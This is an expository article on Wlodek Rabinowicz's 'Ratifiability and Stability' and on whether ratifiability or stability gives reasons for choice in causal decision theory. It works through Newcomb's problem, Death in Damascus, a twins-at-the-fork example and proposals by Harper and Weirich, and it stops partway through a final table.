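# Rabinowicz's "Ratifiability and Stability" and unstable decisions in causal decision theory

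## What is a ratifiable decision, and why did Jeffrey ask for one?

*Ratifiability and Stability* (1988), by Wlodek Rabinowicz, is a paper in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Rabinowicz examines the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey's maxim that a rational agent should make only decisions that still look best once the agent has made them. He concludes that neither this test nor a closely related test of "stability" gives any reason for or against an option. Three years earlier, he had still been willing to give stability some weight.

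### Two ways to average payoffs

Jeffrey's maxim began as a repair to his own theory. In the first edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1965) he advised agents to choose the act with the highest evidential expected value. To find it, the agent takes the act's payoff in each possible state of the world, weights it by the probability of that state given the act, and adds up:

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × payoff of A in S

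Here P stands for the agent's own degrees of belief just before choosing, and P(S|A) is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. Leonard Savage's theory of 1954 had used the plain probabilities of the states instead:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × payoff of A in S

When the states are things the agent cannot influence, this second average is the act's causal expected utility. *Om ratifikationismen* (Rabinowicz 1985), a Swedish article on Jeffrey's maxim, calls it the Savage value. The value depends a good deal on which states are chosen. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) follows David Lewis in treating each state as a complete hypothesis about whether and how outcomes depend causally on what the agent does.

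Jeffrey had a good reason to use conditional weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely. Weights of the form P(S|A) reflect that influence, which unconditional probabilities miss. On Rabinowicz's reconstruction, Jeffrey in 1965 also seems to have assumed that an act the agent knows to have no influence on a state is no evidence about that state. On that assumption, V and U agree whenever the agent is sure that he cannot influence the states, and Savage's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's.

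The assumption is false because an act can be a symptom of a state without causing it, for instance when a third thing causes both. Newcomb-like problems, named after the best-known example, are those in which the agent's choice is evidence about a state that the choice cannot influence.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will choose. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it guessed that the agent would take both. The agent knows the setup.

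| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Then

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and the 1965 theory favours one box by a wide margin. Yet the money is in the box or it is not, and in either case taking both pays exactly 1,000 more. In the usual term, taking both boxes dominates taking one. Causal expected utility respects this whatever the agent believes about the prediction. If p is the probability of a full box, one box scores 1,000,000p, both boxes score 1,000,000p + 1,000, and the difference is 1,000 for every value of p.

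Some philosophers accept the evidential answer, mostly because people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards an irrational choice. Jeffrey agreed with them that one should take both boxes. Taking one box has a high V because news of that choice would be welcome, and he came to think that such good news was no basis for choosing.

### Jeffrey's repair

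Switching to U would have brought causation into the foundations of a theory that Jeffrey had built to do without it, so in the second edition of his book (1983) he tried something more conservative. He distinguished an act from the decision to perform it. Jeffrey thought that the decision to take one box is normally as good a clue to the prediction as actually taking it. So an agent who first supposes that they have made the decision has already counted the clue, and can then compare the acts without counting it again.

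Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes the maxim in what Jeffrey called its romantic form: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." The reasoning behind it appears in a 1981 article, where Jeffrey argued that people act on the beliefs and desires they hold at the end of deliberation, so these, rather than the ones they held at the start, should determine which act is preferable.

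Put formally, let dA be the proposition that the agent's final decision is to do A. The value of any act B on that supposition is

V(B|dA) = Σ P(S|B and dA) × payoff of B in S

and the decision to do A is ratifiable if and only if V(A|dA) is at least as great as V(B|dA) for every alternative B. The agent holds the supposed decision fixed while scoring all the acts, its own and its rivals. He keeps the decision as a candidate only if its own act comes out best, and then repeats the exercise for the next possible decision.

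Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has finally decided to take only the opaque box. The probability that this box is full is then 0.9 whichever act the agent goes on to perform, because the decision has already supplied the evidence about its contents. If the agent has decided to take both boxes, the probability is 0.1, again whichever act follows.

| Supposed final decision | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Ratifiable? |
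|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 900,000 | 901,000 | No |
| Both boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 | Yes |

Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. The agent who makes it expects the boxes to hold little money and would have preferred a different prediction, but given that decision, no available act does better. Jeffrey thus reaches the same answer as causal decision theory while still calculating with conditional probabilities.

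### The screening-off assumption

The calculation assumes that, given the decision, the probability that the box is full is the same whichever act the agent performs. In symbols, P(S|B and dA) = P(S|dA) for every act B. This assumption is called screening off, because once we know the decision, learning whether the agent carried it out gives no further evidence about the box.

For the left-hand side to be defined, the agent must give some probability to deciding on A and yet doing B. Jeffrey therefore required that every final decision be one the agent might fail to carry out. A change of mind does not count as a failure, because it shows that the decision was not final. His examples were a stroke that prevents a prisoner from confessing as planned, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal (the "truth drug") that makes a prisoner confess despite deciding to keep silent. Rabinowicz doubted that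 the requirement could hold in general. I might fail to carry out my final decision to stay at home tonight, but it is harder to see how I could go to the cinema instead without having changed my mind.

Bas van Fraassen raised a more damaging difficulty, which Jeffrey himself reported, about Jeffrey's favourite Newcomb-like problem, a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. If both prisoners confess, they serve four years each, and if both keep silent, they serve one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing dominates, but each prisoner sees his own choice as a strong clue to the other's. With screening off, the maxim works as it did for the boxes. If I have decided to confess, my twin has almost certainly confessed too, so I can expect four years if I confess and ten if I keep silent. In van Fraassen's variant, whatever might stop me from confessing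 after I had decided to would probably stop my twin as well. My silence would then be evidence of my twin's silence, even if I had decided to confess, so I could expect about one year if I kept silent and about four if I confessed. Confessing is no longer ratifiable, and keeping silent is. Jeffrey remained sure that confessing was the right choice, so by his own judgment the maxim gives the wrong answer here.

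Sobel found the variant strained because it is hard to believe in a stroke that hits one prisoner only when it hits the other. His own counterexample doesn't need this coincidence. A man in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal advertisement for popcorn if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if the advertisement works on him. Going would therefore be strong evidence of popcorn. If he had finally decided to stay but then found himself walking to the lobby, he would conclude that the advertisement was at work and that there was popcorn. On that supposition going scores better than staying, so the decision to stay is not ratifiable, while the decision to go is. But a man who is nearly sure that there is no popcorn should surely stay where he is.

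Sobel and Rabinowicz read Jeffrey's concession slightly differently. Sobel thought Jeffrey had given up the maxim as a general solution, and pointed to a late insertion in the 1983 preface, where Jeffrey wrote that it gives the right answer in many of the troublesome cases but "alas!" not in all. Rabinowicz thought Jeffrey had restricted the maxim to cases where screening off holds, and argued with him about those cases. The restriction is generous to Jeffrey because it sets aside van Fraassen's and Sobel's cases. Any fault that remains must lie in the idea of ratifying a decision, not in the machinery.

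In later work Jeffrey responded differently, by questioning whether Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. In *Decision*, he argues that they tend to come with too much information. Suppose the box is full with probability 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, and that 90% of the agents who face a full box take one box. Together these three figures fix the agent's probability of taking one box at exactly one half, so deliberation cannot change it. The complaint is fair against descriptions that include the third figure, but the version worked through above fixes only the first two, which are compatible with any probability of one-boxing strictly between 0 and 1.

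### Stability

Rabinowicz's other target is a simpler property. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines it by means of a conditional version of causal expected utility:

U(B|A) = Σ P(S|A) × payoff of B in S

U(B|A) is what B would be worth if the agent had just learned that he was going to do A. An option A is stable if and only if U(A|A) is at least as great as U(B|A) for every alternative B. Skyrms uses the word "ratifiable" for this property and remarks that Rabinowicz calls it stability. Rabinowicz (1989) writes in *Stable and Retrievable Options* that a stable option maximises expected utility "on the hypothetical assumption that the agent is going to choose it".

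To test whether a decision is ratifiable, the agent supposes that he has made it, then asks what each act would further indicate about the state. To test whether option A is stable, he supposes that he chooses A, updates his beliefs about the states once, and scores every option with the updated probabilities. The stability test therefore doesn't require him to imagine deciding on one act and doing another, and it doesn't need screening off as a separate assumption. When screening off does hold and the agent is practically certain to do whatever he decides, both tests give practically the same scores, as in Newcomb's problem.

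Ratifiability and stability differ in van Fraassen's prison case. Only confessing is stable, because it is better than silence in each state and therefore better on average however the states are weighted. By the same reasoning, a dominant act is always stable and an act it dominates never is.

Applying the definition of stability requires causal judgement, which Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. As Skyrms points out, an agent can apply it only after sorting the world into acts and states that the acts do not influence. Once he has done that, he could simply maximise U without asking about stability.

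### Death in Damascus

Sometimes no option passes either test. The standard case comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which adapts an old story that Somerset Maugham had used in a play. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) traces versions of the story back to the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death knocks at his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

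Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and that the man knows this. He dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the book be right 90% of the time for either city.

| Supposed choice | Value of staying in Damascus | Value of fleeing to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
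| Stay | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Flee | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the man supposes that he will stay in Damascus, Death is probably there and fleeing looks far better, but if he supposes that he will flee, staying looks far better. Neither city is a stable choice and, given screening off, neither decision is ratifiable. Jeffrey guessed that only an agent with pathological beliefs or preferences could lack a ratifiable decision. Rabinowicz was puzzled as to why, and cited this case, from Gibbard and Harper, among the cases that count against the guess. The man's preference for living is ordinary, and his belief in the book is justified.

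The instability remains even when the options are not symmetric. In a version that Khan uses, survival is worth 10 and the journey costs 1. With the same 90% accuracy, the evidential expected value of staying is 1 and that of fleeing is 0, so evidential decision theory now recommends staying. Both choices are still unstable. Supposing that he stays, fleeing has an expected value of 8 and staying has 1. Supposing that he flees, staying has an expected value of 9 and fleeing has 0.

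Tossing a coin to decide is a stable option for the man if Death cannot foresee how it lands. If he supposes that he will toss it, the two cities are equally likely to be in the book, so staying, fleeing and tossing all score 0.5 in the original version. The problem is unstable only when he must choose between the pure acts of staying and fleeing, for example because Death hunts down anyone who randomises.

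Causal expected utility still ranks the two cities, because it uses the beliefs the man actually has before he chooses. Say that he leans towards staying and gives that option a probability of 0.7. His probability that Death will be in Damascus is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

so fleeing has a causal expected utility of 0.66 and staying one of 0.34. He should flee. But once he has decided to flee, his probability that Death will be in Damascus falls from 0.66 to 0.1, and by these after-choice probabilities he ought to have stayed. A defender of stability counts that against fleeing. Rabinowicz came to hold that it is no reason against it, and that the man should go by the 0.66.

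## Why did Rabinowicz hold that stability gives no reason to choose?

In Death in Damascus, requiring stability gives the man no guidance because neither city is a stable choice. A defender of the requirement could use some other rule for such cases, but the thesis of Rabinowicz's 1988 chapter rules out this compromise. He opposed what he called a recent trend of treating ratifiability or stability as at least a necessary condition on a rational option. Considerations of stability, he wrote, "do not provide the agent with reasons for or against different options". If he is right, stability cannot even decide between two otherwise equally good options.

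Rabinowicz was correcting his own earlier view as well as the views of others. The chapter succeeds his 1985 English paper, *Ratificationism without Ratification*, which suggested that stability should carry some weight without being decisive. By 1988 he no longer believed that. His Swedish article on Jeffrey's maxim is a shorter version of the English paper, so its argument predates his change of mind. In that article, he admitted that he had no conclusive argument for either Jeffrey's maxim or causal expected utility. He gave one example in which they conflict and defended causal expected utility in that example against two objections.

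### The twins at the fork

Newcomb's problem does not distinguish between the two principles, because taking both boxes is the dominant act and both principles recommend it. Sobel thought this feature had misled people. He wrote that if someone had promptly constructed problems without a dominant act, it is unlikely that anyone would have proposed ratifiability as a solution. Rabinowicz's example has no dominant act. He also stipulates that screening off holds, so Jeffrey could not dismiss the example as he could Sobel's popcorn case.

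Two travellers, X and Y, have set out from different places to meet. Each has come to a fork and must go left, straight on or right. They will meet only if both go straight, or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road is a little shorter but carries a heavy toll, and the left road is more comfortable than the right. They cannot communicate, wait for each other or toss a coin. These are X's payoffs, and Y's are the same with the roles exchanged:

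| | Y goes left | Y goes straight | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X and Y are psychological twins and know it. They have faced similar problems several times and have always, or nearly always, made the same choice. Usually they both went left, because the worst outcome on the left road (0.1) is better than the worst on either of the other roads. Rabinowicz concedes that they were foolish not to have agreed long ago that one of them would take the right-hand road and that they would share the burden of the harder journey, but it is now too late for them to make that agreement.

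X therefore thinks it likely that Y will go left. He also treats his own decision, whatever it turns out to be, as a strong sign that Y will do the same. For illustration, let X's before-choice probabilities for Y's going left, straight and right be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Let him give probability 0.9 to Y's matching whatever he decides, and 0.05 to each of the other two roads. Going right then has a causal expected utility of

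0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.70

and the same method gives every figure in the table.

| Beliefs used | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| After deciding to go left | 0.15 | −0.45 | 0.90 |
| After deciding to go straight | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| After deciding to go right | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

X should go right according to the probabilities he holds before choosing. He should go straight according to Jeffrey's maxim, because that is the only act that looks best once he has decided on it. If he decides on left, right looks better, and if he decides on right, left looks better.

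The result doesn't depend on these exact figures. Rabinowicz required only that the probability of a match be above 0.8 and the probability of Y's going left be above 0.5. The 0.8 threshold is just high enough to make going straight ratifiable however X divides the remaining probability, but the 0.5 threshold is slightly too low to guarantee that right is the best choice. If X gave 0.51 to Y's going left and 0.49 to Y's going right, left would score 0.59 and right 0.51. Right is the best choice if the probability of Y's going left is above 0.55.

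The two principles can conflict because they use different probabilities. Causal expected utility uses the single set of probabilities X has before choosing, while Jeffrey's maxim uses a separate set to evaluate each of the three decisions X might make. When a choice is evidence about the state, these sets differ, so Rabinowicz found it unsurprising that the principles sometimes favor different decisions.

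The example is also awkward for Jeffrey because the maxim here gives the same advice as the 1965 theory it was meant to correct. If X is practically certain to do what he decides, the evidential expected values are 0.15 for left, 0.40 for straight and 0.05 for right, which is the reverse of the causal ranking.

### Two objections

The twins are in exactly the same position, so if X should go right, so should Y. They will then miss each other and get 0 each, when both could have had 0.5 by going straight. One might object that a principle is unsound if everyone who follows it does worse than they would have done by following another.

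Rabinowicz replies that Jeffrey's maxim has the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma. It advises both prisoners to confess, which leaves them worse off than if both had kept silent. Jeffrey knew this and saw no fault in it, so he could hardly object when causal expected utility has a similar result at the fork.

That reply works only against someone who agrees with Jeffrey about the prisoner's dilemma. A philosopher who favours taking one box would probably also keep silent in the dilemma between twins, and could raise the objection in both cases. Rabinowicz gives a more general example in a note. Two people each choose one of three acts. Each gets 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, 9 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. If each is fairly confident that the other will choose the second act, which Rabinowicz thought natural when they have nothing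 else to go on, each should choose it too. They then get 9 each when 10 was possible. The one-boxer has to give the same advice, because neither choice is evidence about the other and so evidential and causal expected values coincide. Good advice to each person separately can therefore leave all of them worse off than a joint plan would.

The twins' mistake was failing to make such a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "conditional rationality" for evaluating an act given the agent's present circumstances, without counting past mistakes against it. By that standard, turning right can be rational for X even though he should never have got into this position.

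Rabinowicz expected Jeffrey to care more about the other objection, which concerns regret. If X decides to go right, he will become confident, with good reason, that Y is going right as well. He will then expect to miss the meeting and wish he had decided to go left. According to the objection, he should protect himself from this regret by using his after-choice probabilities from the start.

Rabinowicz replies that X, before choosing, believes that Y will go left and is certain that nothing he does can change this. So X must now regard the belief he would acquire by deciding to go right as false, though justified by the evidence he would then have. Rabinowicz asks what reason X could have to be guided by a belief he now takes to be mistaken. On the illustrative figures, X is not certain that the belief is mistaken, but he gives it a probability of only 0.2 now and would give it 0.9 after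 deciding to go right.

The reply is easiest to accept when the later evidence is plainly misleading. Suppose a woman knows that tomorrow someone will show her a convincing forgery. She now thinks that what it says is false, so the fact that she will reasonably believe it tomorrow gives her no reason to act on it today. X's case differs because he thinks that if he does in fact decide to go right, Y is probably going right too, in which case X's later belief will be true.

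X can suppose that he actually decides to go right, and treat the decision as evidence about Y. Or he can ask what would happen if he were to decide this, given that his decision doesn't affect what Y does. On the second supposition, the later belief would probably be false, because Y is probably going left. Rabinowicz's reply relies on this second way of supposing, as causal decision theory does. It will not persuade a one-boxer, who thinks that X should take the evidence into account. But Jeffrey had rejected good news as a basis for choosing in Newcomb's problem, and the main attraction of going straight is the news that Y is probably going straight too.

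A defender of ratifiability could answer that X's after-choice beliefs are better informed, since they take account of his decision. They are, but X doesn't have them yet, and which ones he gets will depend on what he decides. Going straight looks best only if he supposes that he has already decided to go straight. At present he gives a probability of 0.1 to Y's going straight, and he knows that he cannot make it more likely. In 1989 Rabinowicz called heeding stability a form of "wishful acting", and the phrase fits a traveller who pays the toll for the sake of stability.

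If this reply succeeds, Rabinowicz's argument of 1985 supports more than the view he held then, and already points towards the thesis of 1988. The prospect of regret was supposed to count against going right, but it is hard to see why it should count even a little if the regret would rest on a belief that X correctly expects to be false.

### Skyrms's defence of ratifiability

Much of the disagreement is about timing. In *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason*, Sobel (1990) notes that theorists disagree about whether an action should fit the beliefs an agent has just before acting or those she has when she acts. Skyrms (1990) used the later beliefs when he argued that ratificationism is clearly correct in one sense. He claimed that an agent who chooses a ratifiable act (a stable one, in Rabinowicz's term) cannot fail to maximise causal expected utility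 at the moment of action.

In the simplest case this is true by definition. The agent chooses a stable act, does it and updates on having done it, and the act is then best by her new beliefs. Skyrms proved that it also holds when deliberation takes time and the agent's probabilities for states given acts change along the way. He assumed that these probabilities change continuously and that the chosen act A is stable throughout some final stretch of deliberation. Suppose that a rival B scored higher at the end. By then the agent is certain that she is doing A, so B also scores higher on the supposition that she does A. By continuity, B must already have scored higher on that supposition slightly earlier, which contradicts the assumption that A was stable.

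The theorem doesn't affect Rabinowicz's argument, because it uses the agent's beliefs at the end of deliberation to evaluate acts. By that standard X should go straight, but Rabinowicz had asked why X should use that standard while he is still choosing.

Skyrms's ratifiability lemma is a more serious challenge, since its agent just maximises expected utility by the beliefs she has when she chooses. She is undecided now but is about to learn which of finitely many possible results has occurred, whether from an experiment, observation or further thought. She will then update on the result and choose the act with the highest causal expected utility. She knows all this in advance, and also knows which act she will choose after each result, including how she will break ties. Skyrms proved that she must already be certain that she will choose an act that is stable by her present beliefs.

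A small example shows why. A woman will hear a weather forecast before leaving the house. If it predicts rain or a storm, taking an umbrella will be best and she will take one. If it predicts dry weather, she will leave it at home. Suppose that she now learns only that she is going to take the umbrella. She can infer that the forecast will predict rain or a storm. Taking the umbrella is best in both cases, so it is also best when she knows only that one of them holds. In general, if e ranges over the results that would lead her to do A, then for any act B

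U(B|A) = Σ P(e|A) × U(B|e)

where U(B|e) is B's causal expected utility once she has learned e. Act A scores at least as high as B after every one of these results, so it also scores at least as high in the weighted average. That makes A stable. She therefore gives probability zero to choosing any act that is not stable.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only stable option, so an agent with this self-knowledge must already be certain that she will take both. Skyrms points out that causal and evidential expected value then no longer conflict. The evidential expected value of taking one box is undefined, because she assigns probability zero to taking it.

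### A reason or a consequence?

The lemma has a similar effect at the fork. If X knew that he would maximise causal expected utility, and knew how he would break any tie, he would have to be certain of going straight. He would then give probability 0.9 to Y's going straight, and his scores before choosing would be 0.15 for left, 0.40 for straight and 0.05 for right. He would go straight only because it had the highest causal expected utility by his current beliefs, and would not need to count its stability as a further reason. In the original example, X cannot have this self-knowledge, because his probabilities for Y imply that he expects to go left.

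So the lemma shows that stability follows from what the agent knows about herself. The woman takes the umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. Taking it was also stable before she heard the forecast, but that isn't why she takes it.

But perhaps a rational agent ought to have this kind of self-knowledge. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, makes a weaker form of it a condition on acting. Joyce agrees that an agent must always evaluate acts by their current causal expected utility, but holds that the agent should act on this evaluation only if it is consistent with being highly confident of doing what maximises expected utility. X fails this test because going right maximises his expected utility only while he thinks he is unlikely to do it. So, on Joyce's view, X should not go right on the basis of the 0.70.

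Joyce's condition conflicts with Rabinowicz's view that the current score is enough to settle what X should do. But the condition gives X no reason to prefer one road to another. It restricts when he may act on a ranking, which still comes from causal expected utility.

Stability is more clearly useful for predicting what people who know a great deal about each other will do. Skyrms used the lemma to explain a result that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1987. Suppose each player in a game will receive some private information and then maximise expected utility, and all of them know this about each other. By the lemma, each is certain that she will choose a stable act. If someone told her privately which act she was going to choose, she would have no incentive to switch. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

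But an act that such players would choose may have little else to recommend it. In a note, Skyrms describes a game, of a kind that Rabinowicz had discussed in 1986, in which the only stable option is never better than either alternative and is sometimes worse. The following payoffs, with Row's first and Column's second, have this property:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
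| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose that neither player can randomise and that each is certain the other will foresee her choice and respond as well as possible. If Row plans to choose option 1, Column will choose 3, and Row would do better to switch to 3. If she plans to choose 3, Column will choose 1, and she would do better to switch to 1. Only option 2 is stable, because if both players choose it, neither can gain by switching. Yet option 2 pays Row nothing, whatever Column does, while each of her other options might give her a payoff of 1. If she is at all unsure that Column will choose 2, at least one of those options has a higher causal expected utility than option 2. It is hard to believe that she has any reason to choose option 2 instead just because it is stable.

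### When no option is stable

In some problems an agent cannot have the self-knowledge that the lemma requires. Skyrms gives the example of a mean demon who predicts the agent's choice without error and punishes her for it. She loses 50 if she chooses the first act and the demon predicted it, 100 if she chooses the second and he predicted it, and nothing if he predicted the act she didn't choose. As in Death in Damascus, neither act is stable. An agent who met all the lemma's conditions would be certain of choosing a stable act, so nobody facing this demon can meet them all.

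She can come close if she doesn't know how she will break ties. But then she must give probability 2/3 to the first act and 1/3 to the second, so that each has an expected cost of about 33. Both acts then maximise expected utility, and only for that reason does she know that she will maximise it. If she need not know this in advance, she can have any probabilities for her acts and still choose the act that is better by those probabilities. So a rational agent does not need this self-knowledge, at least if rationality consists in maximising causal expected utility.

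Skyrms drew a practical conclusion close to Rabinowicz's. When no decision is stable, an agent who doesn't look ahead may go back and forth without ever deciding. Skyrms wrote that an agent who sees the instability in advance "may as well forget about ratifiability" and choose the act with the highest current expected utility, even though she expects to regret it. He credited this advice to Rabinowicz's 1988 chapter. The advice applies only to problems in which no option is stable. At the fork, X has a stable option, and the case for going right still depends on whether he should choose by the beliefs he has before he decides.

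## Can a weaker demand for stability be defended?

Several philosophers proposed using stability to narrow the options and then choosing among those left in some other way. Rabinowicz opposed these proposals in 1988.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives the simplest version. The agent sets aside the unstable options and takes the stable one with the highest causal expected utility, calculated from the probabilities she has before choosing. Under this rule, X goes straight on at the fork, although that road has the lowest score. Harper lets stability override the scores because an agent who commits to an unstable option immediately has evidence that the commitment is irrational.

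### Letting chance decide

If no option is stable, the rule leaves nothing to choose. Harper's remedy is to count randomised choices (mixed strategies) as options. In Death in Damascus, the best choice is then to toss a coin, even when one city is more attractive to the man than the other. Suppose dying scores −100 and surviving scores 0, and staying adds 5 because the man could visit his mother. The coin toss gives him an expected score of −47.5 wherever Death waits. With any other mixture, his expected score would be lower if Death waited in the city he was more likely to choose.

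Harper also applies the idea to the shell game, a problem that Skyrms devised. The agent takes whatever is under one of three shells, and a predictor who is never wrong has filled them as follows, in dollars:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take shell 2 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Take shell 3 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Taking shell 1 is the only stable pure act, and it pays ten cents. But suppose the agent uses a device that picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and that the predictor's guesses divide in the same proportions when she does. Shells 2 and 3 are then worth $73.33 each and shell 1 is worth nothing, so the randomised choice is stable. Harper's rule favours it over shell 1 unless she is nearly certain that the predictor foresaw shell 1.

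Without the randomising device, the rule leaves the agent with the ten cents. Skyrms notes that randomising could fail because it costs more than it gains, or because the predictor foresees that the agent will randomise, or even how the device will come out. Joyce adds that the agent may be able to ignore the device after seeing the result.

Joyce also describes cases in which the agent can randomise without penalty and it still doesn't help. Suppose that an act is evidence of a brain lesion that would make the act turn out badly. If the agent lets a coin decide, her choice is no evidence about the lesion, so its probability doesn't change. Given that probability, one of the pure acts is normally better than the other. The expected utility of the coin toss is between theirs, so it is not stable either.

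Harper called cases with no stable option "genuinely pathological" and had no qualms about a theory that makes no recommendation in them. But the man in Damascus still has to spend the night somewhere. The difficulty is worse in the shell game, because there the rule does recommend an option, the one that pays ten cents.

### Weirich's weaker test

In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) objected to both results and wanted a rule that works whether or not the agent can randomise. He proposes that a better alternative counts against an option only if switching to it would not lead the agent back to that option. In Death in Damascus it would, because an agent who decides to stay has reason to flee, and on deciding to flee has reason to stay.

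Weirich defines a path from B to A as a series of options, starting with B and ending with A, in which each option scores at least as well as the one before it on the supposition that the agent chooses the earlier one. B opposes A if there is no path from B to A and B scores higher than A on the supposition that the agent chooses A. An option is weakly stable, or "weakly ratifiable" in Weirich's terms, if no option opposes it. Every stable option is weakly stable, because no other option scores higher on the supposition that the agent chooses the stable one.

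Every problem with finitely many options has a weakly stable one. The agent can find it by starting with any option and moving to an opposing option whenever there is one. She can never return to an option she has left. Her moves form a path from each earlier option to the one she has just left, so a path back to an earlier option would also give her a path back to the one she has just left, and by definition there is none. Since there are finitely many options, the search must end at one that nothing opposes.

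The test is easy to pass. Both cities pass it in Death in Damascus, and all three shells pass it in the shell game, so Weirich needs a further way to choose among the options that pass. He uses a problem called the Nice Demon to explain why, unlike Harper, he doesn't use the agent's probabilities from before she chooses. In this problem, a demon has predicted the agent's choice without error and rewards her for doing what he predicted.

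| | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both acts are stable. If the agent, before choosing, assigns probability 0.9 to the demon's having predicted act 1, then act 1 has a causal expected utility of 0.9 and act 2 has one of 0.2, so Harper's rule selects act 1. Yet she is certain that she will get 1 if she does act 1 and 2 if she does act 2. Weirich concludes that act 2 is the rational choice, and that the earlier expected utilities are out of date by the time she decides because they leave out the information the decision itself provides. He grants that act 1 may be a plausible answer when thinking takes time, but he assumes an agent who thinks instantaneously.

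His rule therefore picks, from the weakly stable options, the one worth most on the supposition that the agent chooses it. With a perfect predictor, that worth is the option's evidential expected value. Weirich (1988), in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, acknowledges that the proposal departs from pure causal decision theory. The rationale is that an agent wants her choice to have the best consequences in the circumstances that go with it, and also wants her life as a whole, circumstances included, to go well. The first goal takes priority, so the test of weak stability comes first.

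That priority is enough to rule out taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Supposing that the agent takes one box, taking both would pay 1,000 more, and no path leads back to taking one. In the Nice Demon, though, an agent who follows Weirich does act 2 even when she thinks the demon is nine times as likely to have set things up to reward act 1. She cannot change what he has done, and act 2 looks better only because doing it would be good news about his prediction. Causal decision theorists rejected that kind of reason in Newcomb's problem. Weirich rests his verdict on intuition, and reports that Ellery Eells had the opposite intuition about a problem much like the shell game.

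In the shell game, maximising causal expected utility selects shell 2 if the agent starts out thinking the three predictions equally likely (70, against 40 for shell 3 and about 0.03 for shell 1). Harper's rule without randomising selects shell 1, and Weirich's selects shell 3, which yields 20 if the predictor foresaw that choice. At the fork, where all three roads are weakly stable, X goes straight on under Weirich's rule because that road has the highest evidential expected value. The rule therefore doesn't answer the objection that X would be acting on a belief about Y that he doesn't hold.

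### The conflict with dominance

In *Stable and Retrievable Options*, Rabinowicz argued that Weirich's proposal conflicts with the principle that an agent should not choose a dominated act. The following payoffs, constructed for this report, show how this can happen. The predictor is again perfect.

| | Predicted C | Predicted D | Predicted E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do C | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Do D | 0 | 5 | 2 |
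| Do E | 3 | 0 | 1 |

C yields exactly 1 more than D whatever the prediction was, so C is better than D supposing that the agent does D. But E is better than C supposing C, and D is better than E supposing E. This gives a path from C back to D, so C does not oppose D, and D is weakly stable. C and E are weakly stable as well. Supposing in each case that the agent chooses the act, D is worth 5 and C and E are worth 1 each, so Weirich's rule selects D, even though C dominates it.

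D passes only because a path can lead from C to D through E. No single step leads from C to D, since D is worse than C on any supposition. With only two options, there is no third option for the path to go through, so the problem cannot arise and the rule gets Newcomb's problem right.

Rabinowicz did not think this conflict with dominance was fatal to stability. He proved that it disappears if one requires "moderate" stability, which is somewhat stronger than weak stability but implied by full stability. His other objections apply to weak, moderate and full stability.

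### The two hands

One of those objections rests on a condition he calls indifference, under which two acts are equally worth choosing if, in each state, both would have the same outcome. Weak, moderate and full stability can all violate this condition.

Suppose a woman must choose between two closed boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. She can reach into box 1 with her left hand (A) or her right hand (A′), or she can take box 2 (B). A predictor put the prize in box 1 if he predicted A, and in box 2 if he predicted A′ or B. He is right 90% of the time whatever she does.

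| Supposed choice | Box 1, left hand (A) | Box 1, right hand (A′) | Box 2 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
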